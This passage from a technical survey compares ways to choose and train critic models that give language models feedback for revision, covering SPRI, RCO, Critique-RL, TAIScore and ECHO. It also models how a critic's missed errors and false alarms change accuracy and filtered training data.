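| Seed principles, fine-tuning | Six fixed ones, written for other requests | None |
| SPRI | Written for each request | From Prometheus 2 |

Of the methods compared, only SPRI uses principles written for the request and only it has a separate critic, so either could explain why it wins when it does. The experiments include no condition that keeps the generated principles but removes the critic, replaces it with a different one, or has the base model criticise itself.

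The fine-tuning results give a rough idea of how much each part of SPRI contributes. Averaged over the twelve cases, self-refine scored 1.1 points above direct answers on TruthfulQA. Six fixed principles without critique also scored 1.1 points above direct answers, although people had written them for other requests. SPRI scored 3.8 points above, more than the two gains combined, so something else in SPRI helped. Its principles may have suited the request, Prometheus 2 may have been a better critic than Llama 3 70B, or critiques may work better when there are principles to judge by.

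To isolate the value of fitting the principles to the request, Zhan and colleagues replaced SPRI's principles with one picked at random from the six general-purpose ones. Alignment on the emotional-support task fell by 45.6 per cent on average. That figure comes from the six-call method, which gives the model the irrelevant principle repeatedly. In the single-call version, the fall works out at 23.5 per cent. Both versions compare SPRI's principles with principles about the wrong subject. The psychologists' principles are a better test of what fixed principles can do, since they suit the task without being written for any particular post, and they scored higher than SPRI on alignment.

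The critic may have done little on the emotional-support task. With Llama 3.1 70B as the base model, the call counts suggest that the critic hardly ever triggered a revision. The average number of calls was the same with and without the expert seed, yet the seed raised alignment from 7.77 to 8.17, so more critiquing can't explain the increase.

The Llama 3 8B result suggests the opposite. This model had the most revisions of the four and the largest gain over its plain prompt. A critic may help a weaker model more, but a weaker model may also benefit more from having principles, and four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

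The rubric experiment includes one accidental case of self-critique, in which Prometheus 2 was both base model and critic. SPRI raised its correlation from 0.311 with the plain prompt to 0.333. For Mixtral, which had a separate critic, the correlation fell from 0.307 to 0.288. A separate critic was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. But the base models differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence of how Prometheus 2 would have done with a separate critic.

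Zhan and colleagues write that the critic "does not need to be stronger or larger than the base model". SPRI worked for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B even though the paper's figures suggest that the critic, Prometheus 2, was a weaker judge than either. Even with human-written rubrics, Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of only 0.386 with people's, compared with 0.550 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.556 for Llama 3.1 70B.

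That is encouraging for a team with a small budget. A weaker critic may give useful feedback because it notices different things, or the feedback may hardly matter, in which case almost any critic that accepts most drafts would work. The claim is based on a single critic, and a stronger one might have done much better.

Nobody seems to have tested the critic yet. Zhan's dissertation, dated May 2026, reprints the SPRI results with the same tests of the seeds and adds none of the critic. There doesn't appear to be an independent replication either, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. The easiest useful addition would be to rerun the emotional-support task with the base model as its own critic, since the task has only 30 posts and the code is public.

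## Choosing and training the critic

Zhan and colleagues ran every SPRI experiment with the same critic, so a team can't use their results to choose one. The team's three main options are to download a model already trained to evaluate text, prompt a larger general-purpose model, or train a small critic for its own task.

### Critics that need no training

SPRI uses a ready-made evaluator, Prometheus 2, as its critic. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Prometheus 2* as an open alternative to proprietary judges such as GPT-4, citing transparency, control and cost. Earlier open evaluators often gave scores that differed widely from people's, and they couldn't both score a single text and choose the better of two. Prometheus 2 can do both, and on four benchmarks for each task it agreed with people and proprietary judges more closely than any other open evaluator tested.

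An open model is convenient for a long project because the team can run it on its own machines and keep the same version throughout, so scores from the first week and the last remain comparable. But the benchmarks don't measure whether the model's written feedback helps another model revise.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested larger general models as critics in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using 1,000 requests from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. They first kept the draft and the revising model the same and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. Then they kept the draft and the critique the same and used a larger model to revise. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated how closely the revision followed the critique. WritingBench's own scoring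 model measured how much the text improved. The table shows the changes on a ten-point scale for two of the drafting models.

| Model that wrote the draft | What the researchers enlarged | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Critic, 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | Reviser, 8B to 32B | Same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
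| Llama 3.1 8B | Critic, 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reviser, 8B to 70B | Same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics wrote higher-rated critiques in all five of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, but the texts improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more than with smaller critics. Larger revisers added 0.31 to 0.56 points. Some of that gain probably didn't come from the critique, since a 70B model could improve an 8B model's draft without one. Still, if a team can afford only one large model, the results suggest using it to write and revise, with a smaller model as the critic.

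One request shows how a better critique can be less useful. The request was for a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic recommended a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor more to do, and Qwen3 8B made most of them. The 32B critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue to fit together. Its critique was rated 9.00, against 8.33 for the 8B critic's. But Qwen3 8B used a few of the symbols and left the rest, and the judge rated it 3.50 for following the critique, compared with 8.75 when it used the 8B critic's. In another case, the 32B critic set a 14-line limit for a love poem, along with several other demands, and the revision had 17 lines.

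Kim and colleagues chose these cases to show the problem, and they warn against concluding that small critics are better in general. Still, the cases suggest that a team with a strong critic and a weak base model could take the easy precaution of limiting each critique to the one or two most important changes. SPRI's limit of 128 words per critique may already have had some of this effect.

### Rewarding verdicts, critiques or revisions

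Training a critic requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. Developers have rewarded critics for reaching the correct verdict on a draft, writing critiques that a judge rates highly, and writing critiques that lead to better revisions.

Verdicts are the easiest part of a critique to check, but a critic needs more than correct verdicts to improve answers. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 critiques of maths solutions from a 32B reasoning model, kept only those with the right verdict, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on them. On AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025, fine-tuning raised the share of correct verdicts on the original model's answers from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent, but the share of problems solved after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 per cent.

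Many of the critiques were shallow, reaching the right verdict through faulty reasoning or locating the error without explaining how to fix it. The 80.6 per cent may also overstate the critic's ability. The base model got about 86 per cent of these problems wrong, so if the test used a typical sample of its answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored higher.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, compared the other two kinds of reward. Their method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), gives the critique to the base model, collects several revisions and counts how many are better than the draft. This share is the *critique utility*:

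CU(*c*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_M) / *M*

Here *M* is the number of revisions written after critique *c*. Each *s* is 1 if a judge model prefers that revision to the draft, 0.5 if it finds them equal, and 0 if it prefers the draft. If three of five revisions win and two lose, the utility is 3/5, or 0.6. If one of the losing revisions had tied instead, it would be 0.7.

Training then makes useful critiques more probable. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and RCO sets a target for the probability of each one:

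new probability = old probability × exp(CU/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the average of exp(CU/β) over the critiques of that draft, and β controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. With β = 1 and two critiques with utilities 0.6 and 0.2, the targets are about 1.2 and 0.8 times the old probabilities. A smaller β would widen the gap between these two multipliers.

RCO needs no human labels or answer key, but a lot of computation. Each critic trained on 8,000 drafts, with four critiques per draft and five revisions per critique, for a total of 160,000 revisions. The judge compared each revision with its draft twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias toward whichever text came first.

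For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics on a judge's preferences between critiques, without looking at the revisions. The table shows average utility on new requests as a percentage, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Starting model | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on utility (RCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
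| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Auto-J and UltraCM are ready-made evaluators, like Prometheus 2. Before training, both were less useful than any of the three general chat models, which is a reason to test a ready-made evaluator before relying on it. Training on preferred critiques helped both evaluators, but it did little for the chat models and made Llama 3 8B worse. RCO helped all five models and raised Llama 3 8B's score slightly above the 82.2 of an untrained Llama 3 70B.

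These utilities overstate the improvement because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. When GPT-4 scored the texts from 1 to 10, the drafts averaged 5.25. Revisions averaged 6.33 with the untrained Llama 3 8B as critic and 6.62 with the RCO version.

### Training critics where answers can be checked

In maths and programming, the critic's reward can depend on whether the revised answer is correct. *CTRL*, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), works this way for code. A model first writes programs and then critiques them using the results of test runs, so nobody has to write example critiques by hand. The critic is trained on these critiques and then with reinforcement learning that rewards successful revisions. Once trained, it needs only the problem and the program.

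Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics rewarded only for the revision didn't learn to recognise both right and wrong answers. They trained critics on school maths problems with several versions of such a reward. When the reward was 1 for a correct revision, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers by recommending no change but correcting few wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and led the base model to change right answers to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem in self-critique, where models could revise their answers but couldn't tell which ones needed it.

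Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages:

1. The critic earns 1 if its verdict on the draft is correct and 0 if it isn't. The revision doesn't count yet.
2. The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict on the draft was correct. A penalty also keeps it close to the critic from stage 1, so that it doesn't forget how to judge.

In stage 2, a critic that correctly rejects a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.2 if its advice is useless and 1.2 if the advice leads to a right answer. The table shows the percentage of problems on three maths benchmarks that Qwen2.5 7B solved with a critic trained from the same model. Xi and colleagues ran the CTRL version themselves on maths, although its designers built it for code.

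| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

Both parts of the reward seem to matter, but most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. With a 3B model on MATH, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 36.9 to 44.2 per cent, and the full method reached 48.6. Leaving out stage 1 lowered this to 47.6, and leaving out stage 2 lowered it to 45.9. Running both stages a second time raised the score to 51.0. A team with limited resources should start with supervised fine-tuning, though it can hurt performance, as it did on AQuA.

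RefCritic combines the same two goals in one formula:

reward = *V* + λ · *R*

*V* is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. *R* is the share of the base model's revisions that are correct, and it counts only if the draft was wrong and the critic rejected it. If the critic rejects a wrong draft and three of eight revisions are correct, its reward with λ = 1 is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. The reward is 1 for accepting a correct draft and 0 for accepting a wrong one. Because generating eight revisions per critique takes a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict for the first 600 training steps (λ = 0) and added the revision term for the last 300 (λ = 1).

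| Critic | Qwen2.5 14B, AIME25 | Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | R1-Qwen 14B, AIME25 | R1-Qwen 14B, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.0 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 80.4 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 80.3 |

For Qwen2.5, some of the last increase came from longer training. When Tang and colleagues continued for the same number of steps with the verdict reward alone, the scores were 19.6 and 53.6, so rewarding revisions added about 2 points. For R1-Qwen, a reasoning model, it added 1.2 points on AIME25 and nothing on Olympiad, another set of competition problems. A strong base model may need only a verdict that its answer is wrong to correct it.

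The verdict reward also made the critiques longer, even though it didn't grade their reasoning. The Qwen2.5 critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, apparently because checking a solution in detail leads to better verdicts. SPRI limits its models' output to 256 tokens, which would rule out this kind of checking.

Tang and colleagues also used a 14B critic with stronger models, including QwQ 32B. The critic discarded answers it judged wrong, and a majority vote chose among the rest. With 32 answers per problem, QwQ scored 1.5 points higher than with a plain vote and 1.1 higher than when it filtered its own answers. So a weaker critic can help a stronger model, but here it only judged whether answers were right. It is still unclear whether its written advice would help such a model.

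These rewards don't transfer directly to a pipeline like SPRI, whose replies have no answer key. The nearest substitute would be a set of drafts in which people have marked the principles each draft breaks. The critic's verdict reward could come from those labels, and its revision reward from a judge's preferences, as in RCO.

### Rewarding advice that the base model uses

RCO's reward has a flaw too, because it can credit the critic for an improvement that its critique did not cause. In the earlier example about missing a sister's wedding, the draft recommended a letter although the principles called for a phone call. Suppose the critique says only that the tone could be warmer, but the base model rereads the request and replaces the letter with a call. The revision beats the draft, so the critic is rewarded for its comment about tone.

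Kim and colleagues designed the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore) to close this gap. A judge model, again gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- *Critique quality:* is the critique true of the draft, specific, important and possible to act on?
- *Uptake:* does the revision follow it?
- *Targeted gain:* is the revision better on the point that the critique raised?
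- *Faithfulness:* do the critique and the revision stick to the original request?

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score serves as the reward. No formula combines the other four scores. The judge gives them first so that it has to consider each question before deciding on the final score. The remark about tone would score poorly on uptake and targeted gain, and the judge is instructed to give a low final score when a revision improves for unrelated reasons.

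The critic trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. It writes four critiques of the same draft, the base model revises the draft once for each, and the judge scores all four results. Training then uses each score's distance from the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Scores of 8, 8, 4 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so the values of *A* are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two critiques more probable and the last two less probable. Since all four critiques concern the same draft and the same base model revises it, an easy request can't by itself give a poor critique a high *A*.

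Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in this way as a critic for another copy of Qwen3 8B. They tested the critic in two ways. In the first test, the base model revised its drafts with the critic's help. In the second, a judge picked out the revisions that were better than their drafts, and the base model was trained on 6,000 such pairs with DPO. It then answered without a critic. The table shows the WritingBench scores, out of 100.

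| Critic | After one revision | After DPO, without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |

In direct revision, the 8B critic trained with TAIScore produced an improvement of 2.78 points, compared with 1.49 for the untrained 120B critic. After DPO, the difference shrank to 0.55 points, probably because a bad critique does little harm when a judge discards revisions that are worse than their drafts. A critic's quality therefore matters most when nothing filters the revisions, as in a live service.

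The difference was clearer in human comparisons than on the benchmark. Three students compared answers to 50 of the requests, and the majority preferred the model trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 of them and the one trained with the 120B critic on 7. The method still depended on a large model, since gpt-oss-120B supplied the reward throughout training, but it uses that model for a single training run instead of for every future critique.

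The reward depends heavily on this one judge. To check it, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same critiques and revisions. The two judges shared at least one top choice among the four critiques for 89.5 per cent of the drafts, though ties make such overlap more likely. When neither judge scored a pair of critiques as tied, they agreed on the better one 77.9 per cent of the time.

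Kim and colleagues also trained critics for other base models and then used them with Qwen3 8B. All the critics started from Qwen3 8B and differed only in which model revised the drafts during training. The critic trained with Qwen3 8B raised Qwen3 8B's WritingBench score by 3.63 points after DPO, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3 4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama 3.2 3B. The untrained 120B critic had raised it by 3.08, more than either mismatched critic. So a team that trains a critic and later switches to a different base model may lose the benefit of the training.

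This doesn't contradict the evidence that critics from another family catch more errors, because every critic in the experiment came from the Qwen3 family. The experiment varied which model each critic was trained to advise. A critic from another family, trained to advise Qwen3 8B, might do better still.

### When the base model changes

Training the base model on its own revisions can create a mismatch with the critic, just as swapping the base model can. The base model stops making some mistakes, so a critic that learned to find them becomes less useful. The base model may also become able to follow advice that it couldn't before, and a fixed critic won't adapt to either change.

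Joint training updates the two models in turn. Kim and colleagues split their data into three rounds. In each round, they trained the critic on 2,000 requests with the current base model, then trained the base model on 2,000 pairs that the updated critic helped produce. With the same total amount of data, the WritingBench score rose from 75.96 to 76.72. Part of that increase may come from training the base model on fresh revisions each round instead of on a single batch. A run with three rounds and a fixed critic would separate this effect from the effect of updating the critic.

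*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem more directly with a method called ECHO. The base model is an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop (WebShop) or doing experiments in a simulated laboratory (SciWorld). It attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the base model tries the task again with each one. GRPO then updates both models using the same eight retries.

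The critic's reward depends on the score before the critique, *s*₀, and the score after it, *s*₁:

reward = ln[(1 − *s*₀ + 0.1) / (1 − *s*₁ + 0.1)]

An increase from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a reward of about 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.29. Li and colleagues wanted the critic to keep looking for small faults in almost perfect attempts. GRPO weakens this effect because it compares only critiques of the same attempt, which share one *s*₀. Critiques whose results come closest to a perfect score still get a larger reward, and this seems to help. When the reward was the plain difference in scores, Qwen3 4B's result on WebShop fell from 90.0 to 86.7.

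To see whether mistakes change during training, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure at early, middle and late stages. The typical causes shifted clearly in WebShop and a web-search task, but overlapped more across stages in the laboratory and a household simulation. The critiques also became more specific on WebShop, where general advice fell from 62 to 9 per cent of critiques and advice about a precise error or decision rose from 13 to 42 per cent.

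Freezing the critic lowered Qwen3 4B's scores in all four environments, by 8.3 points on average. On SciWorld, a frozen critic was worse than no critic. Qwen3 4B scored 68.6 with it, 79.1 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 82.9 with ECHO. But the frozen critic seems never to have trained on these tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a stale critic from that of an unskilled one. The WebShop training curves are better evidence of staleness, because the frozen critic did well there at first and fell behind later.

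ECHO's joint training took 11 to 25 per cent more time than reinforcement learning without a critic, which is modest for these gains. A team that runs SPRI to build one dataset doesn't need joint training, because the base model stays the same while the loop runs. It becomes relevant when the team fine-tunes the base model on the results and then runs the loop again, as IterAlign and STaPLe do.

### How explicit rubrics help a small judge

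A more detailed standard can reduce the need for a capable critic. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B both to answer requests and to write a rubric for each one. A much smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored the answers by the rubric, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. It did only part of a critic's job because it gave only scores.

The rubric writer learned from pairs of answers, one presumably better than the other. Many pairs matched a recent answer with one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the model had improved since. A rubric earned more reward the further apart the small judge placed the two answers:

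reward = 0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the judge can read the rubric's layout and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.3, the gap is 0.5, and a readable rubric scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A readable rubric that every answer satisfies scores only the 0.3 for its format, so this reward discourages the easy principles that SPRI's critic can let through.

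During training, the rubrics came to include the expected results of intermediate steps. In a made-up problem, a baker fills seven trays with twelve rolls each and sells half the rolls. A judge has to solve the problem to apply the criterion "the reasoning is correct", but it only has to look for two numbers to apply "states that there were 84 rolls and that 42 remain", which a small model can do reliably.

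After 500 steps of training with these rubrics, Qwen3 8B averaged 69.3 per cent across twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics for the same small judge. A conventional reward model did worst, at 59.7, even though it scored 86.4 per cent on a standard test of picking the better of two answers. Accurate verdicts didn't guarantee useful training here, just as they didn't with RefCritic's fine-tuned critics.

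Stash's *Trend 2 — The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, a summary of workshop papers, reports that in *Self-Evolving Rubrics*, an earlier version of this research, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters led to a score of 70.0, and one with 14 billion to only 66.7. A conference abstract from what appears to be the same project, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, confirms the 70.0 but gives 66.7 as the score for rubrics from GPT-4.1, so the summary may have wrongly attributed that score to the 14B judge. The 0.6B judge in the abstract and the 1.7B judge in *EvoLM* both gave good results, which suggests that a very small judge can be enough, but neither result shows that a small judge is better than a 14B one.

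Stash hypothesizes that small judges force the rubric writer to put the solution into the rubric. A large judge can often pick the better answer even with a vague rubric, so vague rubrics still earn a reward. With a small judge, only a rubric that spells out what to look for produces the right ranking. This hypothesis is plausible, but the result it is meant to explain may be a mix-up.

The approach probably works best where a request has a definite solution. On a set of health questions, *EvoLM*'s rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics about which of two answers was better 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4.1's. Both are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

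To test whether its principles are explicit enough for a small critic, a team can have people mark which principles each of a few hundred drafts breaks, then give the same drafts to a small critic and a large one. If the small critic is less accurate than the large one mainly on vague principles such as "be respectful", rewriting those principles may cost less than running the larger model.

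## How critic errors limit what the base model learns

A critic can pass a bad answer, which leaves the fault in place, or object to a good one, which prompts the base model to change something that was already right. For questions with right and wrong answers, a short formula gives the combined effect of both mistakes on accuracy.

### One round of revision

The formula uses five quantities:

- *p* is the share of the base model's first answers that are right.
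- *t* is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags.
- *f* is the share of right answers that the critic flags by mistake.
- *r* is the chance that the base model repairs a wrong answer once the critic has flagged it.
- *h* is the chance that the base model spoils a right answer once the critic has flagged it.

If the base model leaves unflagged answers alone, one round repairs a share (1 − *p*)*tr* of all answers and spoils a share *pfh*. So

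change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*tr* − *pfh*

This example assumes a critic with *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, along with *r* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.4. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from each of two base models.

| | Weaker base model (*p* = 0.7) | Stronger base model (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 90 | 30 |
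| Right first answers | 700 | 900 |
| Right answers flagged | 140 | 180 |
| Right answers spoiled | 56 | 72 |
| Right after revision | 734 | 858 |

Accuracy rises by 3.4 points for the weaker model and falls by 4.2 for the stronger one, although the critic is equally good in both cases. The stronger model has fewer errors to find and more right answers to misjudge. The change is zero when

*p* = *tr* / (*tr* + *fh*)

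which is 0.30/0.38 here, or about 79 per cent. Below that accuracy the critic helps, and above it the critic does harm.

For a strong base model, false alarms matter more than missed errors. If the critic in the example flagged every wrong answer (*t* = 1) but still flagged a fifth of the right ones, the stronger model would lose 2.2 points. With *t* at 0.6, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20 per cent to about 8 for the model to break even. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same break-even point and shows how strict it becomes for accurate models. At a starting accuracy of 95 per cent, no repair rate can make up for spoiling more than one right answer in 19. The aggressive critics that Xi and colleagues got by rewarding mainly corrections would therefore suit only a weak base model.

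### Measured rates

Most experiments record whether an answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but not whether a critic had flagged it, so they measure only the products *tr* and *fh*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) reports these rates for 29 open models that revised their own answers without a separate critic. The table shows four cases. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The starting accuracies and break-even points are calculated from the published counts, and all figures except those in the last column are percentages.

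| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (*tr*) | Right answers spoiled (*fh*) | Break-even point | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 94 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92 | +6.5 |

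The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one spoiled far fewer right answers but still lost accuracy, because it started with so many right answers that it spoiled more than it repaired. Olmo repaired a smaller share than either but gained accuracy, because it hardly ever spoiled a right answer. The 8B model's first score is suspiciously low for school maths, so its second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first prompt.

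In 39 of the study's 82 combinations of model and test, revising every answer lowered accuracy. On BoolQ, Tianzhu Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers with five different revision prompts. All five prompts lowered accuracy on average. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A critic that words its objections too strongly might raise *h* in the same way.

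*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Self-correction improved accuracy on every benchmark when results were pooled across all models. The rate at which it turned right answers wrong was at most 2.1 per cent on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, but reached 13.25 per cent on two other benchmarks. The paper suggests this is because SAT solutions are easy to check. If so, the break-even point depends on the task as much as on the critic.

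What the base model learns also depends on what a second model contributes. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, then gave each model the other's worked solutions and had it try again. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. With Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. A critique can also mislead a base model, though this experiment tested worked solutions.

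Additional text can also spoil work that was already good. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When it also received material that Mistral wrote for the task, it broke 100.

A team can't work out these rates from accuracy before and after revision. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich points out that GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it might have repaired none and spoiled eight, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. In the first case, the team would need a critic that finds more errors, and in the second, one that raises fewer false alarms. To find out which case it has, the team must compare the two versions of each answer.

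### Repeated rounds

If the rates stay the same and the critic checks every answer again in each round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side. In the example, each round closes 38 per cent of the remaining distance, because *tr* + *fh* = 0.38. Over three rounds, the weaker base model goes from 70 per cent to 73.4, 75.5 and 76.8, and the stronger one goes from 90 to 85.8, 83.2 and 81.6. Both would end at about 79 per cent, so the stronger model would lose its advantage.

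Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the actual results. When they artificially set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0 to 100 per cent, its accuracy converged on the same final value each time. The researchers prompted each model to correct itself by asking the question again, so the theory remains untested for loops with a separate critic.

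With no false alarms (*f* = 0), the formula predicts that accuracy will climb towards 100 per cent. That holds only if the critic has some chance of catching each error and the base model has some chance of repairing it. If the 40 per cent of wrong answers that the example critic misses are always the same ones, 12 of the weaker model's 100 answers will stay wrong however many rounds the loop runs, and accuracy can't rise above 88 per cent.

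SPRI's loop instead stops revising a text as soon as the critic accepts it. Right answers are therefore less likely to be spoiled, but a wrong answer that the critic accepts is never corrected. With the example rates and as many rounds as each answer needs, the weaker model would end with 78.4 per cent of its answers right and the stronger one with 89.2. The stronger model would lose less than one percentage point instead of eleven. This stopping rule therefore suits a team with a strong base model, even if the team could run every text through a fixed number of rounds.

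The gains often disappear sooner than the formula predicts. In the example, the first round adds 3.4 points and the second would add 2.1. But *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports almost no further gain after the first revision, whether models revised their own work or several models took part. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent benefit from more rounds. One likely reason is that the first round repairs the easy errors and leaves errors with a lower *r* for the second.

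### Filtering training data

A team that builds a dataset doesn't have to revise the answers that the critic flags. It can throw them away. The base model then has no chance to repair or spoil anything, so *r* and *h* no longer matter. The share of right answers among those it keeps is

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)]

The example critic keeps 560 right answers and 120 wrong ones from 1,000 of the weaker model's answers, which raises the share of right answers from 70 to 82 per cent. For the stronger model, the share rises from 90 to 95 per cent, although using the same critic to prompt revisions lowered that model's accuracy. Filtering improves the data whenever the critic flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, however strong the base model is.

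The benefit disappears if the critic shares the base model's blind spots, which is more likely when the two come from the same developer. Suppose that *t* drops to 0.2, the same as *f*. The critic now keeps 560 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so the team has discarded a fifth of its data and the share of right answers is still 70 per cent. The critic's acceptance rate would not reveal the problem, because a rate of 80 per cent could also mean that the base model is good.

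In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this benefit the *generation-verification gap*. It is the average quality of a model's answers after a verifier filters or reweights them, minus their average quality before. In the example, the gap is 12 points with the first critic and 0 with the second. When the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is essentially the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured.

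The plain gap makes critics look worse on strong models, which have less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the model's distance from a perfect score. The example critic removes 41 per cent of that distance for the weaker model and 47 per cent for the stronger one.

They tested pretrained-only models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. Usually the model checked its own answers. The gap depended heavily on the task:

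- On trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point for all four sizes of Qwen2, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probably because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.
- On small sudoku puzzles, only models of about 70 billion parameters gained much. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering. Checking a finished grid ought to be easier than filling one in, but the smaller models couldn't do it reliably.
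- On school maths, the smallest models gained nothing with almost any method of checking, while medium and large ones gained a few points.

When different models generated and checked the answers, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. A larger generator's mistakes are presumably harder to spot, which lowers *t*. Song and colleagues found that pairing a small critic with a large base model doesn't always produce a positive gap, which is a warning for teams considering that setup. Kim and colleagues found only slight gains from larger critics, but their critics had to give advice the base model could use, whereas a filter only has to sort answers.

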